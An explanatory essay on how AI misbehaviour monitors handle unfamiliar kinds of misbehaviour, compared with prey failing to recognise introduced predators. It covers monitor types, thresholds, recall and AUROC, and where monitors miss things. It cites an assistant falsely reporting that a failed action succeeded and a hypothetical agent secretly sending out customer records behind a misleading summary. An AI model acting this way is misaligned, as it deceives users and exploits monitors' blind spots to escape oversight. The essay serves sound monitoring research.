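# How AI monitors cope with kinds of misbehaviour they were not trained on, compared with prey meeting unfamiliar predators

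## What do a monitor and a prey animal each have to recognise?

An AI monitor is a model, program or person that reads the behaviour of an AI system and flags what looks like misbehaviour. Developers usually build monitors from examples of misbehaviour they already know, such as dangerous instructions or threats against a user. AI systems also misbehave in new ways, whose defining feature is absent from those examples. Researchers call these cases out-of-distribution. A kind of misbehaviour can be familiar to people and still be new to a particular monitor, as lying about unfinished work is to one trained only on examples of dangerous instructions.

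Ecologists have studied a similar problem for decades. When people introduce predators to new places, the local prey sometimes fail to recognise them, or recognise them but respond ineffectively. Ecologists call this prey naïveté. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, has no history with mammalian predators. It nests on the ground, and its mating calls are easy to locate. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) puts the surviving population at 126 birds.

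### The parts of a monitoring system

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, sorts what an overseer can watch into four channels. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The chain of thought is the reasoning text the model writes as it works on a task. External actions include running code and sending email. The fourth channel is the messages that AI systems send one another when several work together. Many monitors read something simpler, the user's requests and the model's replies.

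The choice of channel limits what a monitor can catch. A monitor that sees only actions cannot see the reasoning behind them. A monitor of written reasoning works only while models reason in text that people can read, and the experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about how long that will last.

Developers rely mostly on four kinds of monitor. One is the guard model, a language model trained on labelled examples to score a conversation as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained theirs on about 85,000 conversations. They took prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model write replies with a set level of harmful intent, and used another model to score how harmful each reply actually was. Those scores determined each conversation's label, so everything the guard model learned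 about "unsafe" beyond its general knowledge of language came from them.

An LLM judge needs no such training set. It is a general language model with written instructions to decide whether a piece of behaviour is misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is now a common way to watch AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), with the judge reviewing the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A probe is a small classifier that reads the watched model's internal activations instead of its text. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and usually see only what an automated monitor has passed on.

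The system then has to act on the flag, and may block the response or report the conversation to the developer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the same two routes for agents, automated safeguards and human review. Even when the monitor flags correctly, the harm can still happen if the action that follows is wrong or comes too late.

### Misses and false alarms

Most automated monitors produce a score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, 100 contain misbehaviour and 900 are harmless. Recall is the share of the 100 that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of the 900 that it flags. The table shows one monitor at three thresholds, with the same scores each time.

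| Threshold | Misbehaviour flagged (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 900) | Recall | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 9 | 37% | 63% | 1% |
| Middle | 76 | 90 | 76% | 24% | 10% |
| Low | 93 | 270 | 93% | 7% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 39 more bad conversations and adds 81 false alarms. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 17 more and adds 180 false alarms. At the low threshold, about three in four flags are false.

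Real traffic is harder for the monitor than this, because misbehaviour is rarer than one case in ten. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in a thousand. Out of a million conversations, the monitor at its high threshold would catch 370 of the 1,000 bad ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones, or 27 false alarms for every catch. Researchers therefore often report recall at a very low false alarm rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that only 1% of safe conversations score above it. That rate holds only for safe conversations like those the monitor was trained on. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

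AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on any one threshold. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect ordering gets 100%. If its scores form two bell curves of equal width, the monitor in the table has an AUROC of about 92%, so it puts roughly 83,000 of the 90,000 possible pairs in the right order. It still misses 63 bad conversations in 100 at the strictest threshold, which shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the only false alarm rate a developer can accept.

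### Archetypes and levels of naïveté

Ecologists at first treated naïveté as a yes-or-no matter. Either the native animals were naïve towards an introduced predator or they were not, and an experimenter found out by checking whether they could tell its scent, sight or sound from that of a harmless animal. (How often wild prey are naïve at all is in dispute, and the evidence is equivocal according to the supplementary material from *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*.)

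*Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators* (Cox and Lima, 2006) argues that introduced predators do more damage in fresh water than on land or at sea because naïveté is widespread among freshwater prey. In its account, continental land animals are seldom naïve because past mixing of faunas has made the predators of different regions more alike. The paper also proposes the idea of a predator archetype, a set of predators against which the same defences work. For a burrowing animal, hawks and eagles belong to the same archetype because diving into a burrow defeats both, but a snake that can follow the animal in belongs to a different one.

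Because an archetype is defined by which defences work, nobody can be sure that a new predator belongs to one until some prey animal has tried the defence. Carthey and Blumstein mention taxonomic family as a practical substitute. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010), in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, are wary of taxonomy because related predators do not always hunt alike. They would compare an introduced predator with the native ones at each stage of an attack, checking whether it meets the prey in the same places, whether it gives off similar cues, and whether the prey's usual response works. Anyone who sorts AI misbehaviour into kinds must likewise choose between using convenient labels and grouping the misbehaviour by which detectors catch it.

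In 2007 the ecologists Banks and Dickman replaced the yes-or-no version of naïveté with three levels, which Carthey and Blumstein set out with examples.

At level 1, the prey does not recognise the predator and so does nothing. Feng and colleagues describe a matching AI case. Their guard model trains on conversations labelled "safe" in which every function call (a request that the assistant sends to an outside program) succeeds. When a call then fails but the assistant tells the user that it has added "buy groceries" to a to-do list, the guard model scores the conversation as safe. A novelty detector, which scores how unlike its training data an input is, not whether it is harmful, flags the conversation because the error message is unfamiliar.

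At level 2 the prey recognises danger but responds wrongly, for instance by freezing in front of a predator that hunts by scent. In a hypothetical AI counterpart, an agent secretly sends customer records to an outside party and then writes a misleading summary. The monitor flags the summary and the system blocks it, but the records have already been sent.

At level 3, the prey makes the right response but performs it too poorly for it to work. For example, it runs, but the new predator runs faster. Suppose that in the same case the monitor flags the transfer itself and sends it to a human reviewer who can stop it. If the reviewer has a two-hour queue and the transfer takes ten seconds, the transfer will finish before the reviewer sees the flag.

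Carthey and Banks later added a fourth level, for prey that over-respond. An animal that hides far longer than it needs to will escape the predator but lose feeding time.

Recall measures performance only at level 1. A monitor with 100% recall could be part of a system that fails at level 2 or level 3 every time, and an experiment that counts flags would not show those failures. Similarly, much of the experimental work in ecology, as Carthey and Blumstein point out, reports whether prey can tell a predator's cue from a harmless one, and prey that can do so may still die in large numbers.

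### Telling cues apart, and readiness to respond

A wallaby smells a fox and keeps eating. The scent may mean no more to it than a rabbit's would, or the wallaby may recognise the difference but be hungry enough to take the risk. An observer who records only that it kept eating cannot know which.

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to pull these two explanations apart, originally for experiments in which people listen for a faint tone in noise. Sumner and Sumner, in *Signal detection*, explain it for students of animal behaviour. The same stimulus produces a slightly different internal value each time, so tones form one bell curve of values and plain noise forms another. Where the curves overlap, mistakes are unavoidable. The listener picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "yes" to anything above it. Two numbers then describe the listener:

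- sensitivity, d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)
- criterion, c = −[Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The hit rate is the same as recall. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and the criterion (c) is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. For the monitor in the table, d′ is 2.0 in every row, while c falls from 1.33 at the high threshold to 0.29 and then −0.48 at the low one, so the threshold changes how readily the monitor flags but not its sensitivity.

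Sumner and Sumner analyse experiments that support this well, in which trained ferrets reported whether they heard a tone in background noise. In one version all the tones in a day had the same loudness, and in another the loudness varied from trial to trial. The ferrets' hits and false alarms followed different patterns in the two versions because their criterion differed, while d′ at each loudness was the same. With one ferret the experimenters also varied how much water it could earn at the "yes" and "no" spouts. Its hits and false alarms rose and fell together, close to the curve that the theory predicts for a d′ of 1.4. That curve is the receiver operating characteristic, and AUROC is the area under it.

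The distinction matters for new kinds of misbehaviour because the remedies differ. Suppose the monitor in the table, at its middle threshold, meets a new kind and its recall drops from 76% to 26%, with false alarms still at 10%. Its d′ has fallen from 2.0 to about 0.6. Lowering the threshold could bring recall back to 76%, but it would raise the false alarm rate to about 53%. If recall had instead fallen to 37% because an engineer raised the threshold, moving it back would restore 76% recall with 10% false alarms.

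The formulas for the two numbers assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do. A low d′ can mean that the new misbehaviour leaves little trace in what the monitor reads, or that the monitor makes poor use of a trace that is there, and d′ alone does not show which.

Prey also differ in which cues they use. Sih and colleagues call chemicals from injured prey a general cue, because any messy predator causes their release, as does an injury that no predator caused. A specific cue comes from only one predator. Prey that rely on general cues respond to more unfamiliar predators, but also to more harmless things. *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019) uses a mathematical model based on detection theory. In the model, prey that evolved where safe and dangerous situations were easy to tell apart can be more vulnerable to new predators.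 Field data would have to confirm this result.

### What the comparison is good for

Ecologists have long treated whether an animal noticed a predator and whether its response helped as separate questions, which a single recall figure combines. They can also compare populations with different past exposure, such as island animals that lost their predators and animals that kept theirs. AI researchers have to create such differences by choosing what goes into a training set. Biology is therefore a good source of questions about monitors, but it is not evidence about how they behave. Because natural selection and individual learning shape a wallaby's reactions, while training on labelled text shapes a guard model, the wallaby's failure to notice a cat gives no reason to expect anything in particular of the guard model. Finding out how monitors behave requires experiments on monitors themselves.

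Biologists have drawn security lessons from antipredator behaviour before. In *Fourteen Security Lessons from Antipredator Behavior*, Blumstein (2008) addressed terrorism, insurgency and biosecurity. Blumstein favours defences that work against more than one threat, and warns that frequent false alarms lead to habituation, the fading of a response after repeated harmless exposure. As a military example, Blumstein cites Egypt's 40 exercises on Israel's borders before the 1973 war, which led Israeli analysts to discount a build-up of troops there. Raphael Sagarin, who invited Blumstein into the working group on these ideas, put adaptability first in a shorter list in Washington Technology's *Five security lessons from the natural world* (2009).

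Most of the fourteen lessons are arguments by analogy, but Blumstein and Elizabeth Madin tested habituation on people. They studied the public scale of terrorist threat that the US Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2002, which had five levels, only two of which had been used. Visits to the department's preparedness website and calls to its information line fell over the following years, and the threat level had no significant effect on either once the analysis accounted for the passage of time. Habituation would explain this, but Blumstein and Madin note that it is also possible that people had looked up what they needed early on and had no reason to return.

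Blumstein left it to future research to determine whether unfamiliar threats require new defences or whether general and adapted ones are enough.

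## When do prey fail to recognise an unfamiliar predator?

Since 2018, three large reviews have examined how often wild prey are naive towards introduced predators. Each is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many separate experiments on a common scale. All three found that land animals generally recognise introduced predators. Their findings differ on whether it matters how closely a new predator resembles the native ones, and how long the prey have lived with it.

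### Three reviews

Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, covered the widest range of animals, drawing on 40 studies. Overall, prey in the sea and in fresh water were naive towards introduced predators, while prey on land were not. The marine result differs from what Cox and Lima expected, which was naïveté mainly in fresh water. Naïveté was strongest where the introduced predator had no native relative in the same genus. It also faded over time, and Anton and colleagues estimated that prey take around 200 generations on average to start defending themselves.

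*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* reports that hard clams showed no sign of recognising the Asian shore crab, a recent arrival. The crab itself recognised a native predator but defended itself badly. When the experimenters tethered crabs of three species in the field for 24 hours, predators ate every Asian shore crab, but only one blue crab and one green crab. Tethered crabs cannot run away, so free crabs might fare differently. A meta-analysis led by Faria (2025) found that the gap in feeding rates between introduced and native species tended to be wider in fresh water than elsewhere. That fits with freshwater prey being more vulnerable, though feeding rates do not show whether the prey recognised the danger.

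Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, examined 94 responses to predator cues in Australian mammals. People brought cats and red foxes to Australia about 150 years ago, and both predators contributed heavily to its mammal extinctions. Australian mammals consistently treated foxes as a threat. Banks and colleagues suggest that thousands of years of living with the dingo, another member of the dog family, may have prepared them for foxes.

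The animals also reacted consistently to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they reacted by taking more risk. In Banks and Dickman's terms, this is a level 2 failure, in which prey recognise the predator but respond wrongly. Seven studies are too few to show how common this is. Banks and colleagues concluded that a simple failure to recognise foxes and cats does not explain the damage these predators still do, and that researchers should examine whether prey respond in the right way.

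Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, used the strictest selection criteria. They kept only experiments that exposed small wild mammals (under 5 kg) to the scent of a larger mammalian predator (1 to 14 kg), and only where the prey had been born locally and lived alongside that predator. They excluded laboratory and enclosure experiments, and any that used captive-bred or relocated animals. This left 26 studies with 134 experiments, covering 36 prey species, 12 native predators and six introduced ones. Each introduced predator had lived alongside the prey for less than 200 years.

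They measured wariness with Hedges' g, the average response to the predator's scent minus the average response to a control scent, divided by the standard deviation pooled across the two groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Hedges' g was 0.6 for both native and introduced predators, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.9 in each case, so prey typically reacted to both, but modestly. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.6 means that a random response to predator scent is warier than a random response to the control about 66% of the time.

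Wallach and colleagues then looked for the patterns that naïveté should produce. They measured how distantly each introduced predator was related to its nearest native counterpart, and how much the two differed in six traits, including diet, hunting style and hours of activity. Neither measure predicted how wary prey were. The number of years or prey generations since the predator arrived did not predict it either.

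Body mass did predict how strongly prey reacted to predator scent. The prey ranged from about 10 grams to 2 kilograms, and heavier species reacted more strongly, with a similar effect for native and introduced predators. Wallach and colleagues think this is because predators are more likely to eat the heavier animals in that range. Cats in Australia, for example, are most likely to take native mammals of around half a kilogram. On this reading, prey respond to how dangerous a predator is to them, wherever it came from. The underlying studies did not report how many animals the predators killed, so the analysis had to use body mass as a proxy for risk.

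### Why the reviews disagree

| | Anton and colleagues | Banks and colleagues | Wallach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Land, freshwater and marine animals worldwide | Australian mammals | Small wild mammals worldwide |
| Material | 40 studies | 94 responses | 134 experiments from 26 studies |
| Had the prey lived with the predator? | Some had | Some had | All had |
| Likeness to native predators | Less naïveté where a native predator shares the genus | Dingoes may have prepared prey for foxes | No effect found |
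| Time since arrival | Naïveté fades over about 200 generations | Not a main result | No effect found |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different prey. Anton and colleagues found naïveté in water but none overall on land, and Wallach and colleagues studied only land mammals. The average of 200 generations for prey to lose their naïveté comes from animals in all three habitats, and may not hold for mice and bandicoots. If it did, most of Wallach's populations should still have been naive, but they were already as wary of the introduced predator as of native ones. For a mammal with a generation of a year or more, 200 generations is longer than any of these populations had lived with that predator.

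The choice of predators also affects a review's results, because prey respond weakly to predators that rarely eat them, and this looks the same as naïveté. Wallach and colleagues give the example of Australian rock rats, which react more to northern quolls (cat-sized marsupial carnivores) than to dingoes. The rats have lived alongside quolls for longer, but quolls may also be the greater danger to them, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

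Whether the prey already lived with the predator probably matters most. Wallach and colleagues point out that the earlier reviews mixed experienced and inexperienced prey. Comparisons within a single species suggest that experience could change the result a good deal. Northern brown bandicoots respond more to fox scent where foxes live than where they do not. Wild bilbies, a rabbit-eared burrowing marsupial, respond to the scent of the cats around them. But Wildlife Australia's *Naive Bilbies Sniff Out Canine Foe* describes bilbies that had never met a mammalian predator. When the experimenters left cat droppings at their burrows, these bilbies came fully out, just as they did for rabbit droppings.

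Wallach's null results are also less firm than they sound. The estimated effect of time was an increase in Hedges' g of 0.003 per prey generation, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.014. Over 100 generations that allows anything from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 1.4. The interval for the difference in traits is similarly wide. The data do not show that wariness grows with time or shrinks with strangeness, but they could not have ruled out a sizeable effect of either. The equal averages for native and introduced predators are the better evidence. (Whether recognition of one predator carries over to a similar one is something that experimenters can test directly, by training prey on the first and presenting the second.)

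A later field trial, *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024), supports those equal averages. The researchers tested desert mammals in Australia, where foxes are newcomers, and in Israel and California, where they are not. They mixed 30 pieces of peanut into trays of sand, so that an animal had to dig longer for each successive piece. A frightened animal should give up sooner and leave more food behind. Beside each tray they put either fox droppings or the droppings of a local plant-eater, and cameras recorded the animals' behaviour.

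The animals spent more of their time on watch near fox droppings, and the increase was similar inside and outside the fox's native range. Australian animals also spent less time at the tray when they smelled fox, while the Israeli and American ones stayed longer. Fox scent did not change how many nuts the animals ate in any of the three places, possibly because many carried the nuts off to eat elsewhere. Wooster and colleagues then pooled their results with older ones, for a total of 80 experiments, and again found no clear difference between the fox's native and newer prey. Most of those experiments come from Wallach's data and the two teams share several authors, so only the field trial is a new test.

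### The populations nobody can test

Wallach's sample included only populations that had survived the arrival of their predator. Populations that failed to recognise the predator and died out could not be in it, so judging all prey populations by this sample would be survivorship bias.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Foxes reach an island with ten species of small mammal. Four species recognise them as predators and survive. Of the other six, five die out within a few decades and one learns in time to survive. A century later, an ecologist tests the five remaining species and finds all of them wary of fox scent. Each measurement is correct, but only four of the original ten species would have passed the same test when the foxes arrived. The ecologist also cannot tell which of the five learned to be wary and which were wary from the start.

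Wooster and colleagues cite an assessment that attributes the extinction of 13 Australian mammals to foxes, and a report that three species of potoroo (small relatives of kangaroos) died out about ten years after foxes became established in parts of New South Wales. Jolly and Phillips, in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, describe the arrival of a new predator as a race between adaptation and extinction, in which prey often die out before they can adapt. Wooster and colleagues accept that species which did not recognise foxes probably went extinct, leaving the wary ones behind.

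Nobody can now find out how many of the vanished species were naive. Foxes may have killed animals that recognised them as predators, and Wooster and colleagues suggest that habitat loss or the absence of larger predators could explain some of the declines. The evidence from survivors can support a narrower claim, as Wallach and colleagues say themselves: populations that survive first contact are usually wary afterwards. They add that their results cannot predict whether a predator introduced in future would wipe out its prey. Most of the species in the wild studies were not threatened, and only one study of a threatened species, the bilby, met their selection criteria.

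The developers of an AI monitor can make the same error. Suppose that whenever someone discovers misbehaviour the monitor missed, the developers retrain it on examples of that misbehaviour and put further examples in a test archive. After two years the archive holds 300 cases of three kinds. The monitor flags 270 of them, so the developers report a recall of 90%. In that time the watched system has also misbehaved 200 times in two other ways. The monitor flagged none of these cases and nobody noticed them, so they are not in the archive. Recall over all 500 cases is 54%.

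The 90% figure is accurate for misbehaviour that the developers have already met. It does not show how the monitor did even on those three kinds when they were new, since an earlier version missed them and they were added to the archive for that reason. Unlike the ecologists' sample, which lacks the prey that did not survive, the archive lacks the misbehaviour that was never discovered. Developers are also better able to correct the error, because ecologists cannot repeat the arrival of foxes in Australia. A developer can remove one kind of misbehaviour from the training set, retrain the monitor and measure its recall on that kind as if it had just appeared.

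### Recognition without exposure

Wallach and colleagues write that "short-term naivety to unfamiliar predators, native and not, is well supported", but they reject the idea that prey stay naive for many generations while living with a new predator. Among their examples of short-term naivety are North American moose in places where wolves and brown bears had been gone for decades. These moose reacted less to the sounds and scents of both predators, and more of them died at first when the predators came back. Captive-bred animals also often die soon after release, and both native and introduced predators kill them.

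The moose had lost contact with predators that their ancestors knew well, and some animals quickly stop recognising predators after such a loss. In 2003 Australian scientists moved northern quolls to two offshore islands to save them from poisonous cane toads spreading across the mainland. Mongabay's *Release the cats* (2022) reports that in 2016 a team trained quolls to leave the toads alone and returned them to Kakadu National Park on the mainland. The training worked, but the reintroduction failed because of dingoes.

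Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested the quolls' reactions in cages. To reach food, a quoll had to push its snout through a hole in a box, and the experimenters lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. Mainland quolls avoided the predator-scented holes, and so did their captive-born young, which suggests that mainland quolls do not need to meet a dingo to fear one. Island quolls showed no aversion to either scent after only 13 generations, or 13 years, on the island. The study compared the mainland with one island population, so it cannot show whether natural selection or chance removed the fear.

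These quolls' ancestors had lived with dingoes for thousands of years, but that long shared history did not protect the island animals. Developers who retrain a monitor mainly on recent cases could check for a similar loss by keeping the old test cases and seeing whether the monitor still flags the kinds of misbehaviour it used to catch.

Isolation from predators does not always remove every response to them. The sheltered bilbies that ignored cat droppings still came out of their burrows less fully when they smelled dog droppings, although they had no more experience of dogs than of cats. Dingoes have been in Australia for about 4,000 years and cats for a small fraction of that. The response that remains can also depend on whether prey see or smell the predator. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) describes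 experiments on captive tammar wallabies from populations that had lived without mammalian predators for 9,500 years. The wallabies tried to escape from a stuffed fox but did not react to the smell of one. They would have seemed naive in an experiment that used only scent. Wallach's review covers only scent experiments, because its search found no suitable ones with sounds or other cues.

The main work by Frank and colleagues concerns prey that may never have gained the ability to recognise a predator. It builds on *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (Carthey and Banks, 2012), which surveyed Sydney residents living near national parks about their pets and the cone-shaped holes that bandicoots dig in lawns at night. Among the 197 yards analysed, those with dogs had fewer fresh holes than those without pets, but those with cats did not. Most owners kept their dogs indoors at night,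 so the dogs were probably not just chasing the bandicoots away. Carthey and Banks concluded that Sydney's bandicoots had learned to avoid dogs through long experience of dingoes, and that some 200 years with cats had not been enough for them to learn to avoid cats.

Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so if the dingo explanation is right, Tasmanian bandicoots should not avoid dogs. Frank and colleagues tested this by surveying 548 residents of Hobart. Neither dogs nor cats made any difference to how often people saw bandicoots or found their droppings. Yet the danger was real, because more than 25 residents reported that a pet had killed a bandicoot. Frank and colleagues take the results as support for the dingo explanation, and as a sign that 200 years with dogs is too short for bandicoots to start avoiding them. If they are right, Tasmanian bandicoots are a counterexample to the quick adaptation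 that Wallach and colleagues describe.

The comparison between the two cities is weaker than it looks. The Sydney result came from bandicoot holes, which Frank and colleagues did not ask about because people in Hobart could have confused them with the diggings of other animals. Sightings of bandicoots were the only measure that both surveys used, and in both cities they were unrelated to whether the household kept a dog. The two populations may differ in the way that Frank and colleagues propose, but showing this would require a survey that counted the same signs in both places.

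This matters for conservation because fenced reserves and islands free of introduced predators may keep a species alive while making it unfit to live anywhere else. Carthey and Blumstein note that defences against a lost predator may persist if other predators remain. Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, studied this in woylies, a small endangered marsupial. They compared a reserve that had no mammalian predators with one that still held the chuditch, a native quoll, and compared each with a population outside the fences that faced both chuditch and introduced predators. They concluded that a low level of predation inside a reserve may be enough to preserve the woylies' defences.

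## How far does learned recognition spread to other predators?

When prey react to an unfamiliar predator because it resembles a known one, biologists call it generalisation of recognition. Australian mammals, for example, may be wary of foxes because they already knew dingoes. Surveys of wild animals cannot show whether this is the reason, since nobody controlled which predators those animals had met. Generalisation is easier to test on fish and tadpoles in tanks, because they can start with no experience of predators.

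### The standard experiment

Most of this work relies on alarm cues, chemicals that escape from the skin of an injured fish or tadpole. Others of its species fear these chemicals without having to learn to, and they come to fear whatever they smell or see at the same moment. Brown, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Generalization of predators and nonpredators by juvenile rainbow trout*, used the method on young hatchery trout that had never met a predator. It has four steps:

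1. Collect the cues. The experimenters kept each predator unfed in clean water for three days and saved the water. They made the alarm cue from the skin of 23 trout.
2. Teach the prey. Each trout, alone in a tank, received a little water that smelled of pumpkinseed sunfish, followed at once by alarm cue. Control trout received the same odour followed by plain water.
3. Test the prey on one odour. A day later the experimenters watched each fish for five minutes, added an odour, and watched for five minutes more.
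4. Compare the groups. A frightened trout feeds and moves less. If the trained trout cut back more than controls that smelled the same odour, the lesson explains the difference.

The test odours came from the pumpkinseed and from three other predators, each more distantly related to it than the last. Trained trout fed and moved less when they smelled the pumpkinseed or the longear sunfish, which belongs to the same genus. They did not react to the rock bass, which is in the same family but another genus, or to the yellow perch, which is in another family. (Brown and colleagues mention a weak response to rock bass in their abstract, but it was not statistically significant.) Wild rainbow trout live alongside all four predators, so ignoring the bass and the perch could be fatal.

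The trout may have reacted to the longear sunfish because they noticed that its odour was new but treated it as dangerous for its similarity to the one they had learned. Or, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, they may have been unable to tell the two sunfish apart.

In an earlier experiment, Ferrari, Gonzalo and colleagues (2007) taught fathead minnows to fear the odour of lake trout (*Generalization of learned predator recognition*). According to a summary by Chivers, Mitchell and colleagues in *Background risk influences learning but not generalization of predators*, the minnows also reacted to brook trout, from the same genus, and less strongly to rainbow trout, from the same family. They did not react to pike, which are dangerous but only distantly related, or to suckers, which are harmless. The weaker reaction to rainbow trout means the minnows must have detected some difference between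 its odour and that of brook trout.

Recognition can also spread by sight. In *Learning specificity in acquired predator recognition*, Griffin, Evans and Blumstein (2001) trained tammar wallabies to fear a fox. Chivers and colleagues report that the trained wallabies then also responded to cats but not to goats, while untrained ones responded to neither. (Tammars are sometimes more fearful than this. The captive ones that Frank and colleagues describe tried to escape from a stuffed fox.) Chivers and colleagues suggest that the trained wallabies may have responded to the forward-facing eyes that foxes and cats share. But cats differ from goats in many other ways, and a test with only those two animals cannot show which difference mattered.

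### Relatedness and likeness

In the fish experiments, recognition weakened the more distantly the new species was related to the known one. But relatedness predicts the spread of recognition only to the extent that relatives give off similar-smelling cues. Thapa, Crane and colleagues (2024), in *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment*, found a case where it fails within a single species.

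Researchers taught wood frog tadpoles to fear the odour of either larval or adult diving beetles, and the next day tested each tadpole with the odour of one of the two stages. Tadpoles that had learned to fear one stage also reacted to the other. In a second experiment, with tiger salamanders, tadpoles reacted only to the stage they had learned to fear. Those trained on larvae reacted to adults no more than untrained tadpoles did.

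Thapa and colleagues had expected recognition to carry over in both species. The beetles' bodies change more drastically than the salamanders' do, but their odour seems to stay much the same. A salamander that moves onto land rebuilds its skin, grows new glands and excretes its nitrogen in a different form, and any of these changes could alter its smell. Diet could also matter, because in the laboratory the adult salamanders ate earthworms and the larvae ate bloodworms, while both stages of beetle ate the same food. The experimenters starved all the animals for a day or two before collecting odours to reduce traces of food, but some differences may have remained.

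These results suggest that taxonomic family, which Carthey and Blumstein mention as a stand-in for the predator archetype, is a poor guide to how far recognition will spread. In minnows, recognition extended to other members of the predator's family. In Brown's trout, it extended only to other members of the genus, and in tadpoles it did not last across all stages of a single salamander's life.

Douglas Chivers and Maud Ferrari co-authored all these fish and tadpole studies, so fewer independent groups have found the pattern than there are papers reporting it.

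### How the lesson changes the spread

Prey can learn how dangerous a predator is from a single lesson. *Threat-sensitive learning and generalization of predator recognition by aquatic vertebrates* (2009), a doctoral thesis on minnows and tadpoles, reports that the concentration of alarm cue in the lesson determines how dangerous the animals learn the predator is, and that the spread of recognition to other predators depends on this learned level of danger.

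In *Can prey exhibit threat-sensitive generalization of predator recognition?*, Ferrari, Messier and Chivers (2008) taught some minnows that brown trout were a severe threat and others that the trout were a mild one. As Chivers and colleagues describe the results, only the minnows taught that brown trout were a severe threat also feared rainbow trout.

Prey that learn to see a predator as a severe threat may appear to fear more of its relatives than prey that learn to see it as a mild one, only because stronger fear is easier to measure. Suppose that prey always react half as strongly to a relative as to the predator they know. If severe training makes them cut their activity by 60% when they smell the known predator, they will cut it by 30% for the relative. If mild training produces a cut of 20%, the relative will produce a cut of only 10%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

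Chivers and colleagues describe another result that overall strength cannot explain. Ferrari, Crane and Chivers (2016) taught tadpoles either once or five times that rainbow trout were dangerous. Those taught five times reacted more to brown trout, a close relative, and less to brook trout, a more distant one, than those taught once. This raises the question of whether training a monitor on many more examples of one kind of misbehaviour could make it better at detecting close variants and worse at detecting distant ones.

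Chivers and colleagues tested whether living in a dangerous place makes tadpoles extend a learned fear to more predators. Twice a day for eight days, they added the scent of crushed tadpoles to some pails and plain water to others. They then taught tadpoles from both groups to fear rainbow trout. They waited nine days before testing them, because tadpoles from dangerous surroundings fear any new odour for a while.

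Tadpoles from dangerous pails reacted more strongly overall than those from safer pails, but both groups reacted most to rainbow trout and less to brown and brook trout, and neither generalised to goldfish. Chivers and colleagues had expected the tadpoles from dangerous pails to fear all trout equally, because an unfamiliar animal is more likely to be a predator where predators are common. The experiment used 30 to 35 trained tadpoles for each combination of background and odour, which makes it unlikely that background danger has a large effect on how far recognition spreads. Chivers and colleagues note that a greater contrast in danger, or a wider range of test species, might still reveal an effect.

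### What the damselfish had learned

To find out which features an animal has learned to recognise, and not just which species it fears, an experimenter has to separate features that normally occur together. *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators* (Mitchell, Chivers and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments that did this with lemon damselfish, a small fish of the Great Barrier Reef.

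Young damselfish drift in open water before they settle on a reef, where around 60% die within two days, mostly eaten by predators. The experimenters caught damselfish just before they settled and taught them to fear the odour of the moon wrasse, a predator. In an earlier study by the same team, which kept the predators' diets constant, damselfish came to fear every relative in the wrasse's genus, including harmless ones. The new experiments varied the diets, which also affect how a fish smells.

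The first experiment used 210 damselfish. The moon wrasse and the other predators ate small cardinalfish, while the harmless species ate squid, roughly as they would in nature. Neither food contains a chemical that damselfish fear by instinct. Trained damselfish fed less when they smelled the moon wrasse or the six-bar wrasse, a predator in the same genus. The smell of the variegated wrasse, a predator from the same family, reduced their feeding somewhat. They ignored two harmless wrasses, one from the moon wrasse's genus. They also ignored the brown dottyback, a distantly related predator, even though it had eaten cardinalfish too.

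When the damselfish seemed to tell predators from harmless fish, they might only have been telling the diets apart, because every predator in the experiment had eaten fish and every harmless species had eaten squid. In the second experiment, on 119 damselfish, Mitchell and colleagues fed each diet to both the predatory six-bar wrasse and the harmless blunt-headed wrasse. Trained damselfish feared either species when it had eaten fish, the harmless wrasse no less than the predator, and ignored either when it had eaten squid.

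The third experiment, on 181 damselfish, tested whether they know from birth that a fish-eater is dangerous, by changing the diet of the moon wrasse they learned from. Damselfish that had learned from a squid-eating moon wrasse feared the harmless wrasse when it had eaten squid, and ignored the six-bar wrasse when it had eaten fish. The table combines the last two experiments.

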